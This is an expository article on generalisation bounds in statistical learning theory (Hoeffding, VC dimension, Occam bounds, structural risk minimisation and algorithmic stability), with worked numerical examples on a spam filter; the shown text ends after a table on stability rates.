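# Why simple models generalise: bounds from stability, robustness and sparsity

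## What a generalisation bound promises

In machine learning, a computer infers a general rule from examples, and the rule is useful only if it also works on new cases. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse the rule can do on new cases than on the examples it came from. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, trace to Russia in the 1960s. The field became widely known in the 1990s through the support vector machine, a method for sorting data into two classes.

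Much of the interest in these bounds comes from the old advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. A physicist whose measurements lie almost on a straight line will blame the scatter on measurement error before drawing a curve through every point. Whether this habit has any justification beyond taste depends partly on what "simple" means, and learning theorists have defined it in several exact ways. A simple rule may be one that has a short description, changes little when one training example changes, reacts little to small changes in its input, or uses only a few features of the data. Each definition leads to a different bound, but all the bounds share the same setting.

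### The setting

To build a spam filter, a company collects 10,000 emails, and its staff label each one as spam or not spam. A learning algorithm takes the labelled emails and returns a *predictor* (or hypothesis), a rule that assigns a label to any email. The *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors from which the algorithm can choose. One such class contains every rule that counts the links and capital letters in an email, multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results, and flags the email when the total passes a threshold.

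The theory assumes that every email, old or new, is drawn independently, along with its label, from one fixed probability distribution. This distribution can be unknown and can have any shape. It may include labelling mistakes, in which case even the best possible filter will sometimes be wrong.

A *loss* assigns a number to each prediction, here 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The *true risk*, R, is the predictor's average loss on fresh draws from the source, which for this loss is the probability that the filter mislabels the next email. The *training error*, R_emp, is its average loss on its 10,000 training emails, and the *generalisation gap* is the true risk minus the training error. A filter that gets 3% of its training emails wrong and 5% of new ones has a gap of 0.02. The company can find the training error by counting, but the true risk depends on the unknown distribution.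 A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the true risk by adding a margin that the company can calculate to the training error.

### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose first that somebody wrote the filter before the company collected any email. Each of the 10,000 emails is then a separate trial in which the filter errs with probability R, and the company is in the position of a gambler who estimates the bias of a coin from 10,000 tosses. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far off such an estimate can be. For losses between 0 and 1 and n examples,

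P(R − R_emp ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To prove this, let D be the true risk minus the loss on one email, so that D has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1. The gap reaches t exactly when the n values of D add up to at least nt. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(s × the sum) reaches exp(snt), and a non-negative quantity reaches a positive level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Because the emails are independent, the mean of exp(s × the sum) is the product of n separate means. Each of these is at most exp(s²/8), as for any variable with mean zero in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

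Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number delta and solving for t turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − delta,

R ≤ R_emp + sqrt(ln(1/delta) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3.0, and the margin is sqrt(3.0/20,000), or about 0.012. If the filter misjudges 3% of the sample, the bound puts its true risk at no more than 4.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many emails. The margin grows slowly as delta shrinks, and is still only 0.026 when delta is one in a million. A two-sided version, which also limits how far the training error can exceed the true risk, replaces 1/delta with 2/delta and gives a margin of 0.014 at delta = 0.05.

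The formula includes nothing about the predictor, so simplicity does not affect the bound yet. A one-line rule and a neural network with a billion adjustable weights get the same 0.012, as long as their makers finished them before seeing the data.

Practitioners rely on this case whenever they hold back a test set, a batch of labelled examples that the algorithm never uses. The filter is fixed before anyone scores it on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. But a test set uses up labelled data, and it measures only one finished filter. The score doesn't explain why one way of learning tends to produce filters that do well and another does not.

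### What the probability refers to

The probability in "with probability at least 0.95" is over the random draw of the sample. If many companies each drew their own 10,000 emails from the same source and scored the same fixed filter, the true risk would be at most 0.012 above the measured error for at least 95% of them. The rest would have misleading samples, and might not be able to tell from their data.

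The guarantee describes the learning procedure before the training sample is drawn. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, cautions that a company that has already seen a low error cannot conclude from the bound alone that the true risk is probably low. It needs a further argument. One, in the manner of the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that either the observed error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened, and the exceptional case can be dismissed. Another is that anyone who always acts on such bounds will be wrong only a small fraction of the time. Sterkenburg accepts that such guarantees do provide a justification, which seems reasonable, but the extra step is easy to miss.

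### What independent draws exclude

The proof needed independence to split the mean into a product. In *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain that the two parts of the assumption play different roles. Independence means that each new example brings as much information as possible, and the common source means that this information is about the phenomenon being studied.

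Both halves of the assumption can fail for email. If the 10,000 messages are really 100 newsletters, each delivered to 100 people, the company has only 100 independent draws, and the margin grows from 0.012 to 0.12. Spammers also change their wording, so a bound computed from last year's mail limits the filter's risk only on mail like last year's. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say the assumption fails badly in drug discovery, where testing is expensive and chemists carefully pick the few compounds they test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest. Time series are also a problem because neighbouring observations overlap. Researchers disagree about how often the assumption holds in practice. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and mentions Glenn Shafer as more sceptical.

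### Choosing with the same data

A learning algorithm picks its predictor after looking at the data, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate this with a memoriser. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. The memoriser returns the stored label for any number in its training set and +1 for any other number. Its training error is 0 and its true risk is 1/2, however many examples it stores. Bousquet and colleagues give a more extreme example, a predictor that is right on every training example and wrong everywhere else, so the gap between its training error and its true risk is 1.

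A less extreme example than memorisers shows the problem more clearly. Take 1,000 spam filters, each of which labels every possible email by a coin toss made once and then kept. Every filter has a true risk of one half. For any particular filter, the chance that its error on 10,000 emails falls more than 0.012 below one half is about 0.7%, well under the 5% that Hoeffding's inequality allows. But among 1,000 filters about seven will do this, and the chance that none does is less than one in a thousand. An algorithm that picks the filter with the lowest training error will typically return one with an error of about 0.484. With a million such filters, the lowest training error would be about 0.476, but the chosen filter would still be wrong on half of all new mail.

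Bousquet and colleagues explain that each predictor has its own set of misleading samples. Each set is rare, but the sets differ between predictors, so any given sample is misleading for some predictors in a large class. Choosing the lowest training error favours those predictors. The proof fails for a predictor that depends on all 10,000 emails, because its losses on them are no longer independent trials with mean R. Schmidt (2023) likewise notes in *Testing for Overfitting* that standard concentration results, which include Hoeffding's inequality, do not hold for a predictor evaluated on its own training data.

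### Controlling the whole class

One fix is to require the training error to be close to the true risk for every predictor in the class at once, a property called *uniform convergence*. If it holds, the guarantee covers whichever predictor the algorithm chooses from the class, however it chooses.

For a class of K predictors the argument takes one line. The probability that at least one of K events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that some predictor has a gap of t or more is at most K exp(−2nt²). Solving for t as before gives a margin of

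sqrt((ln K + ln(1/delta)) / (2n)).

For the 1,000 coin-tossing filters, the bound is 0.022, which is above the winner's typical gap of 0.016. For a million filters it is 0.029. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching a thousand times as many adds only 0.007.

Most useful classes are infinite, since weights and thresholds can take any value. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) handles infinite classes by counting labellings instead of predictors. For example, a rule might flag an email when it has more than some number of links. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on 10,000 emails they produce at most 10,001 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings.

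The true risk still depends on how a predictor behaves everywhere. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore compared the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If a predictor's training error is far from its true risk, its errors on the two samples will probably differ too, and that difference depends on only 2n points. Let G(2n) be the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n points. They showed that the chance that at least one predictor in the class has a gap above t between its training error and true risk is at most 4 G(2n) exp(−nt²/8). Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* gives the result solved for t. With probability at least 1 − delta, every predictor's gap is at most sqrt((8/n)(ln G(2n) + ln(4/delta))).

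The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, summarises G in one number. A class shatters a set of points if its predictors can produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The link-counting rules have VC dimension 1, because no threshold flags an email with two links but not one with five. Weighted sums of p features with a threshold have VC dimension p + 1. However, the number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, the rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax). These rules have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a can be chosen to make the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

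If the VC dimension is a finite number d, then G(2n) is at most (2en/d)^d once 2n is at least d. This bound is polynomial in n, whereas G(2n) is 2^(2n) for a class that can memorise any labels. The fundamental theorem of the field, as Sterkenburg presents it, is that a class has uniform convergence, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

The margins can be large. At n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the filter that weighs links against capital letters has VC dimension 3 and a margin of 0.16, thirteen times that of a filter fixed in advance. With 100 features the margin is 0.72. At 227 features it passes 1 and the bound becomes *vacuous*. It is still true, but it rules nothing out, because the loss can never exceed 1. Some of the looseness comes from the constants in the proof. The link-counting rules get a margin of 0.11, while a finite class with one predictor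 for each way those rules can label 20,000 emails would get 0.025.

### A small gap is not a small error

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and take a filter that never flags anything. Its true risk is 0.5 and its training error will be about 0.5, so the gap is close to zero and the bound holds, but the filter is useless. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf define a classifier as generalising well if its training error is a good estimate of its true risk, whatever that risk is, so this filter generalises well. The memoriser has zero training error but a large gap. A good filter needs both a low training error and a small gap.

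Uniform convergence limits how much worse a predictor chosen by training error can be than the best in its class, but the best may itself be poor. *Empirical risk minimisation* returns the predictor with the lowest training error. Suppose every predictor in the class has a training error within t of its true risk. The returned predictor's true risk is then at most its training error plus t. Its training error is no higher than that of the best predictor in the class, which is at most the best predictor's true risk plus t. The returned predictor's true risk is therefore within 2t of the best in the class. For a class with two members, "flag everything" and "flag nothing", t is 0.015, so the method comes within 0.03 of the better one, which is wrong on half of all mail.

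Shrinking the class of predictors tightens the margin but usually makes the best predictor in the class worse. Sterkenburg stresses that how far to shrink it depends on what people know about the problem. For example, the theorem can't be used to determine whether links and capital letters are good signs of spam.

### Controlling the predictor that the algorithm returns

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every predictor in the class, including those that the algorithm would never return. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report the common criticism that the worst-behaved predictor determines how loose the bound is, although sensible algorithms tend not to pick it. VC bounds are often uninformative for neural networks. Zhao notes that they become informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and many working networks have far more parameters than examples.

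The other fix is to look at how the algorithm uses its data. An algorithm that ignores the emails and always returns the same filter has a margin of 0.012, even if its class contains every filter imaginable, while a memoriser with the same class has no useful margin. The two differ only in how much the returned predictor depends on the particular examples in the sample, which can be measured in several ways. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff measured it by how much the predictor's loss changes when one example is removed, and an algorithm is called stable if this change is small. Another measure is the number of bits needed to write the predictor down. The bound for it follows from almost the same argument as the sum over K predictors above, with the failure probability divided unequally among the predictors.

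## Bounds from short descriptions

The bound for K predictors gave each one an equal share, delta/K, of the failure probability, but the shares can be unequal. Seldin's *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, calls delta a "confidence budget" and divides it unevenly among the predictors.

### Dividing the failure probability

Give every predictor h in the class a weight p(h) of zero or more, so that all the weights together sum to at most 1. The class can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one after another. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to h alone with failure probability p(h) × delta, gives

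P(R − R_emp ≥ sqrt(ln(1/(p(h) × delta)) / (2n))) ≤ p(h) × delta.

The chance that at least one predictor exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of these probabilities. That sum is delta times the total weight, so it is at most delta. With probability at least 1 − delta, every predictor in the class therefore satisfies

R ≤ R_emp + sqrt((ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / (2n)).

Learning theorists call this the Occam bound, after William of Ockham, the medieval theologian usually credited with the advice to prefer simpler explanations. When each of K predictors has weight 1/K, it is the same as the earlier bound for a finite class. When the weights are unequal, a predictor of weight 1/2 has a margin of 0.014, slightly larger than the 0.012 for a filter fixed in advance, and a predictor of weight one in a million has a margin of 0.029.

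The learning algorithm can use the training data in any way to choose the predictor, but the weights must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. Suppose someone trains the memoriser of the previous section, whose true risk is 1/2, and only then gives it a weight of 1/2. Its training error is zero, so the formula would wrongly bound its true risk by 0.014.

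### Weights as description lengths

One convenient way to choose the weights is to encode every predictor in binary with a *prefix code*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Someone reading a stream of bits can therefore always tell when a codeword has ended. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, but adding 11 would violate the condition because 110 begins with 11.

We give each predictor whose codeword has L bits the weight 2^−L. To see that these weights sum to at most 1, suppose we toss a fair coin, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the results spell a codeword. Because no codeword is a prefix of another, each codeword of L bits appears with probability 2^−L. Each run produces at most one codeword, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. Without the prefix condition, every string could be a codeword, and the sum would be infinite because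 the 2^L strings of each length L have total weight 1.

Conversely, for any weights that sum to at most 1, there is a prefix code in which the codeword for h has log2(1/p(h)) bits, rounded up. Weights and description lengths are therefore equivalent up to rounding, and each bit of description adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator under the square root. Langford (2005) states in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that, in any language fixed before the data arrive, predictors with shorter descriptions have tighter bounds.

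For spam, a rule might consist of tests such as "more than five links", joined by "and" or "or". One test takes 25 bits:

- 7 bits to pick one of 128 features
- 15 bits for the threshold
- 1 bit for "more than" or "at most"
- 1 bit for "and" or "or"
- 1 bit to show whether another test follows, which makes the code a prefix code

A rule with two tests takes 50 bits to describe. Its weight is 2^−50, ln(1/p(h)) is 34.7, and at n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05 the margin is sqrt((34.7 + 3.0)/20,000), or about 0.043. A rule with twenty tests takes 500 bits and has a margin of about 0.13. If the two-test rule gets 4% of the training emails wrong and the twenty-test rule gets 1% wrong, the bounds on their true risks are 0.083 and 0.142. For the bounds to match, the longer rule's training error would have to be almost nine percentage points lower than the shorter rule's. These are upper limits, so the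 twenty-test rule may still be the better filter.

The bound becomes vacuous at about 28,850 bits, which is 1,154 tests or 2.9 bits per training example. In Seldin's example of decision trees, the description length grows exponentially with depth. Each tree has d yes-or-no questions in a set order and a label for each of the 2^d possible sequences of answers. A code needs d + 1 bits to state the depth and 2^d bits to list the labels. At depth 3 the code takes 12 bits and the margin is 0.024, at depth 10 it takes 1,035 bits and the margin is 0.19, and at depth 15 the bound is vacuous.

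### How tight the bound is

The derivation adds up the failure probabilities of all the predictors, which is wasteful when many of them fail on the same samples. Langford showed that the sum can be nearly exact, using a problem in which every feature is a noisy copy of the label, the noise is independent from feature to feature, and each predictor reads off one feature. Some predictor then violates the bound, in its exact binomial form, with probability at least delta − delta². At delta = 0.05 this is 0.0475, while the theorem allows 0.05. No bound that uses only n, delta, the weight and the training error can therefore be much tighter in general. More information helps a great deal when predictors resemble one another. If all the predictors are identical, the correct margin is the one for a single predictor.

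Langford also tried the Occam bound on real data sets, with a code that records the choices a training algorithm makes as it runs ("second option, third option, first option"). He compared it with the bound from the usual practice of holding back 20% of the data as a test set. With all the data used for training, the Occam bound was never vacuous, and it was better than the test-set bound on some of the smaller data sets.

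A predictor with no training errors gets a much smaller margin. If its true risk is above some level e, the chance that it gets all n examples right is at most (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). Setting this equal to p(h) × delta and solving for e gives

R ≤ (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / n.

This bound has no square root, so a 50-bit rule that fits all 10,000 emails has a true risk of at most 0.0038, and a 500-bit rule at most 0.035. For rules with no training errors, the bound rises linearly with description length. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, saw the same pattern in an experiment with yes-or-no functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. They picked functions at random from those that fitted 100 training examples and had a complexity, measured by a compression algorithm, below a cap. Once the cap passed the complexity of the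 true function, the error on the remaining 28 input combinations rose linearly with the cap.

### The 1987 theorem

The best-known result of this kind came from computer science, where researchers also cared how long learning takes. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined a class of rules as learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability, find a predictor with low true risk, whatever the source of the inputs and whichever rule in the class produced the labels. The algorithm's running time can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that a class is learnable whenever some polynomial-time method can find, for any sequence of observations, a nearly shortest hypothesis that agrees with all of them.

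Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in their chapter *Occam's Razor*, define "nearly shortest" precisely. Let d be the number of bits in an input, s the length of the shortest description of the true rule, and n the number of training examples. An *Occam algorithm* returns a predictor that makes no training errors and has at most (ds)^a × n^b bits, where a and b are constants and b is less than 1. The predictor can therefore be far longer than the true rule and can grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly than the sample.

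This condition is enough because the bound for error-free predictors divides the description length by n. Suppose the algorithm may use up to 10 × sqrt(n) bits. With 10,000 examples it can return a 1,000-bit predictor, and the bound on its true risk is 0.070. With a million examples the limit rises to 10,000 bits, but the bound falls to 0.0069. A lookup table that stores every training example takes d + 1 bits per example, so its length is proportional to n and the bound stays above 1 however many examples there are.

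Kearns and Vazirani describe this kind of learning as compression. Anyone who has the inputs and the predictor can reconstruct all n labels, so a predictor much shorter than n bits captures a pattern in the labels. The theorem requires only a nearly shortest predictor because finding the shortest one is often computationally hard.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the true rule belongs to a known class, and most collections of email would not meet these assumptions. The weighted bound above needs neither assumption, but it does not guarantee that an algorithm can find a rule with a low training error.

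Blumer and colleagues left open the converse question of whether every learnable class has an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. It covers classes in which one can efficiently amend any rule to handle a list of exceptions without leaving the class. The length of the predictor in Board and Pitt's construction depended on delta, a limitation that Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

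### Nested classes and structural risk minimisation

There are too many filters with real-valued weights to give each one its own codeword. PAC-Bayes bounds solve this problem by spreading prior weight over a continuum of predictors. Another solution is to assign prior weight to whole classes of predictors. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues published a version of their theorem that uses VC dimension instead of description length.

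Take a sequence of classes, each containing the one before, with finite VC dimensions d_1, d_2 and so on. Give class k a weight w_k, chosen before seeing the data, so that the weights sum to at most 1. The bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis applies to class k with failure probability w_k × delta, and adding up the failure probabilities works as before. With probability at least 1 − delta, every predictor in every class satisfies

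R ≤ R_emp + sqrt((8/n)(d_k ln(2en/d_k) + ln(4/(w_k × delta)))),

where k is any class that contains the predictor and 2n is at least d_k. *Structural risk minimisation* is the rule of choosing the predictor and the class that make the right-hand side smallest. Empirical risk minimisation looks only at R_emp. Structural risk minimisation accepts a higher training error if the complexity term falls by more, which Sterkenburg describes as trading fit for simplicity.

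For example, suppose a filter flags an email when a polynomial in its number of links is positive. The polynomials of degree at most k give a class of VC dimension k + 1. Let w_k be 2^−k, and suppose the best filter of each degree has the training error shown.

| Degree | VC dimension | Training error | Margin | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.168 | 0.228 |
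| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.189 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.290 | 0.320 |

Empirical risk minimisation over all four rows would return the polynomial of degree 10, while structural risk minimisation returns the one of degree 2. Leaving the degree open makes little difference to the margin, which would have been 0.164 instead of 0.168 if degree 2 had been fixed in advance.

The class of polynomials of every degree has infinite VC dimension, so uniform convergence fails for it. Structural risk minimisation still gives a valid bound for whichever polynomial it returns, because the margin can differ from one degree to another. But the company can't calculate beforehand how many emails it needs, since that depends on the degree that turns out to fit.

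### Short codes for complicated rules

The derivation of the Occam bound does not require rules with short codewords to be simple. Suppose we take the code for spam rules, give one particular twenty-test rule the codeword 0, and put a 1 in front of every old codeword. The result is still a prefix code. The margin of the twenty-test rule falls from 0.13 to 0.014, while the margin of a two-test rule rises only from 0.043 to 0.044. The twenty-test rule now has the better guarantee, which is as valid as the old one provided that we chose the rule before seeing the emails.

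Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes the same point with a family of very long rules. Shalizi lists all possible classification programs in order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than n. For n = 10,000 examples, this leaves 1,229 programs. If one of them classifies every example correctly, the bound for a finite class puts its true risk at no more than 0.001. Most of these programs are enormous, and the largest serial number has so many digits that their count is itself nearly 40,000 digits long. But 11 bits are enough to identify any one of the 1,229. Shalizi concludes that the proofs work because short programs are scarce, and that any equally scarce set of programs would do.

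The choice of code affects how useful the bound is. An arbitrary list of 1,229 programs will probably contain none that sorts email well, and then the bound is a training error near one half plus a small margin. Seldin notes that the bound is tighter when the weights happen to favour predictors with low training error, and looser, though still valid, when they don't. The theorem does not settle whether any code should be preferred to the rest.

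### Simple predictors and simple classes

A class of short formulas can still have infinite VC dimension, like the earlier rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax). To see how the single parameter a can fit any labels, suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 should be labelled −, + and −. If a is 1011π, then ax is 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π at the three points. The sine is negative when the whole-number part of the multiple of π is odd and positive when it is even, which gives −, + and −.

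Each digit of 1011 except the last stores one label, 1 for minus and 0 for plus. Multiplying 1011 by a point shifts the decimal place so that the digit storing that point's label decides the sign. A value of a with enough digits can therefore produce any labels on the points 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10^−10,000. The class shatters sets of every size, so empirical risk minimisation over it can fit pure noise.

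The complexity lies in the number of bits needed to write down the parameter a, which a count of parameters ignores. To store 10,000 arbitrary labels, a needs at least 10,000 bits, and the Occam bound for a codeword of that length is 0.59. If the labels were coin tosses, the true risk would be 0.5, so the bound holds. If the maker of the filter instead allows only values of a that fit in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 members, each with a margin of 0.035.

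VC dimension is a property of a class, and Sterkenburg argues that the simplicity in learning theory's guarantees also belongs to classes, not to single predictors. The rule that labels x by the sign of sin(3x) has the same short formula in every class that contains it. Its margin is 0.012 if somebody fixes it before seeing the data, but uniform convergence does not give a margin if an algorithm picks it from all the sine rules.

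## The stability bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff

The margins in the VC and Occam bounds depend on the other predictors that an algorithm might have returned, which makes the bounds useless for some algorithms. A nearest-neighbour rule gives a new email the majority label of the k most similar training emails. With k = 1 it can fit any labels on any set of distinct emails, so its class has infinite VC dimension. In the 1970s statisticians nevertheless proved bounds for such rules by showing that one training example has little effect on their predictions.

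Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, compared the true risk with the *leave-one-out error*, which is found by training the rule n times, leaving out a different example each time, and counting how often the rule mislabels the example left out. They showed that the mean squared difference between the true risk and this error is at most a constant divided by n. For k = 1 and n = 10,000, the typical difference is at most 0.025. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, proved that the probability of a large difference falls exponentially with n. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, named the property behind such results "hypothesis stability". They also introduced a weaker property,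 error stability, which requires only that the predictor's true risk changes little when one example is removed.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned these ideas into a general method. They bounded the gap only for the predictor that the algorithm returns, rather than for every predictor in the class, so their method works even when nobody can describe the class. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, stress that stability is a property of the learning rule, not of the class.

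### Uniform stability

Take an algorithm that always returns the same predictor for the same examples, whatever order they come in. Train it on a set S of n examples, then train it again without the ith example, and compare the losses of the two predictors at some point z, which can be any input with any label. The algorithm has *uniform stability* beta if

|loss of A(S) at z − loss of A(S without i) at z| ≤ beta

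for every training set S, every i and every z, where A(S) is the predictor that the algorithm returns for S.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every training set and every point, including training sets that would almost never occur and points that no customer will ever send. But as Zhang notes in *Algorithmic Stability*, it does not involve the probability distribution of the data. Beta can therefore be worked out by studying the algorithm alone, which is why the bound can be calculated.

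Replacing an example is the same as removing the old one and adding the new one. Each step changes the loss at any point by at most beta, so the replace-one stability gamma is at most 2 beta.

The definition places no restriction on the form of the predictor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that stability in general favours no kind of hypothesis and depends only on how sensitive the output is to the training set. A stable algorithm can return a predictor that takes a million lines to write down, as long as those lines hardly depend on any one example.

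### The average gap

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the generalisation gap is small on average over all the samples the company might have drawn.

Let z be one of the training emails and z′ a new email from the same source. Averaged over samples, the true risk is the mean loss of A(S) at z′, and the training error is the mean loss of A(S) at z, since the order of the examples does not matter and every training email therefore has the same average loss. Because z and z′ come independently from the same source, swapping their names leaves all averages unchanged. The average training error is therefore also the mean loss at z′ of the predictor trained with z′ in place of z.

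Both averages are now losses at the same email, z′, so the expected gap is the mean difference in loss between a predictor trained on z and one trained on z′, with all other training examples the same. The two training sets differ by one replacement, so the expected gap is at most 2 beta.

### How far the gap can move

A small average gap does not rule out a large gap on the company's particular sample. The second step limits how much the gap can change when one training example changes.

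The true risk is an average of losses at new points. Replacing one training example changes each of these losses, and so their average, by at most 2 beta. The training error is an average over the n training examples. The loss on each of the n − 1 examples that stay also changes by at most 2 beta. The removed example and its replacement are different points, so stability does not limit the difference between their losses, which could be as large as M. This difference is one of n terms in the average, so it contributes at most M/n. The gap between the true risk and the training error therefore changes by at most 4 beta + M/n.

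### McDiarmid's inequality

The third step uses an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. Let F be a quantity calculated from n independent examples, and suppose that replacing any one example changes F by at most c. Then

P(F − mean of F ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

Hoeffding's inequality is a special case of McDiarmid's inequality. If F is the average loss of a fixed predictor, with losses between 0 and 1, then replacing one example changes F by at most 1/n, and the right-hand side becomes exp(−2nt²). McDiarmid's inequality also covers quantities that are not averages of independent terms, such as the gap of a predictor that depends on all the examples.

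The proof extends the earlier one for Hoeffding's inequality. We reveal the examples one at a time and, after each one, calculate the mean of F over the examples still hidden. This running mean starts at the overall mean of F and ends at F itself. Because the examples are independent, each new example shifts the running mean by an amount that has mean zero and stays within an interval of length c, whatever the earlier examples were. The rest of the earlier proof applies, with the n shifts replacing the n values of D. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, 2025) includes a proof of the inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

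### The theorem

Let F be the generalisation gap and c be 4 beta + M/n. Then nc² is (4n beta + M)²/n, and the probability that the gap exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/(4n beta + M)²). Setting this equal to delta, solving for t, and adding the 2 beta from the first step gives the theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff. With probability at least 1 − delta,

R ≤ R_emp + 2 beta + (4n beta + M) × sqrt(ln(1/delta) / (2n)).

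The formula does not include the VC dimension, the number of predictors or the description length. Dekel and Nguyen (2011), in *Algorithmic Stability*, conclude that a uniformly stable algorithm with a low training error has a good bound on its true risk even if its hypothesis class is too rich for uniform convergence.

The same argument gives a bound in which the leave-one-out error replaces the training error and beta replaces 2 beta. The two bounds are nearly identical, and Bousquet and Elisseeff infer that their method suits only algorithms for which the two errors are close. The memoriser, which returns stored labels and answers +1 for everything else, has a training error of 0 but a leave-one-out error of about 1/2, because it mislabels every −1 example when that example is left out.

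### Worked example: the sample mean

Suppose a company records, for each of 10,000 newsletters, the fraction of recipients who opened it. Its algorithm predicts the fraction for the next newsletter by taking the mean of the recorded fractions. The loss is the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is at most 1, so M = 1.

To find beta, remove one number x and let m be the mean of the others. The full mean differs from m by (x − m)/n. Both x and m lie between 0 and 1, so removing x moves the prediction by at most 1/n, and the absolute loss at any point moves by no more than the prediction does. So beta is at most 1/n, or 0.0001. The theorem gives a margin of

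0.0002 + (4 + 1) × 0.0122, or about 0.061.

If the mean differs from the recorded fractions by 0.10 on average, its expected error on the next newsletter is at most 0.161. This margin of 0.061 is about five times the 0.012 margin for a predictor fixed in advance.

Part of the excess comes from counting a replacement as two removals. Replacing one number also moves the mean by at most 1/n, so gamma is 1/n, half the general rule's limit. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stability and Generalization* (2021) gives the theorem in terms of replacement, with a margin of gamma + (2n gamma + M) × sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)). For the sample mean, this margin is 0.037.

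The actual gap is much smaller than the margin of 0.061. Suppose every newsletter has a single recipient, who opens it with probability 0.15, so each recorded number is 0 or 1. The expected gap is then about 0.00003, below the limit of 0.0002 from the first step of the proof. The gap exceeds 0.004 in about one sample in twenty, so the margin is about fifteen times larger than it needs to be for this source. But the theorem has to hold for every source and every algorithm with the same beta, and some of them have larger gaps.

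### Stability and the lowest training error

The median, not the mean, minimises training error under absolute loss, but it is far less stable. Suppose 5,000 of the numbers are 0 and 5,000 are 1, so that the median, by the usual convention, is 0.5. Removing a single 0 changes the median to 1 and raises the loss at the point 0 from 0.5 to 1. The median therefore has a beta of at least 0.5, which makes the bound vacuous. The median still generalises, because the class of constant predictions is small enough for uniform convergence, but that does not follow from this theorem.

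In the single-recipient example, the mean is more stable than the median, so it has a better guarantee on its generalisation gap, but its true risk is higher. The mean predicts about 0.15 and has a true risk of about 0.255, while the median is almost certain to be 0, which has a true risk of 0.15.

Whether minimising the training error is stable depends on the loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff argue that a stable algorithm must depart significantly from empirical risk minimisation and accept extra training errors in exchange for a less complex predictor. This fits the median, but it is too strong as a general rule. If the loss is the squared difference instead of the absolute difference, the mean minimises the training error, beta is at most 2/n, and the margin is about 0.111. Zhang works out a similar case for the mean of a set of vectors and also finds stability proportional to 1/n. Adding a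 penalty on complexity can make minimisation stable when the loss alone does not.

### How fast beta must shrink

The margin contains the product of 4n beta and sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)), which grows like beta × sqrt(n). If beta stayed constant while the sample grew, more data would make the bound worse. The table gives the margin for three rates at which beta might fall.

| Beta | Margin at n = 10,000 | Margin at n = 1,000,000 |
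|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.061 | 0.0061 |
| 1/n^(3/4) | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1/sqrt(n) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

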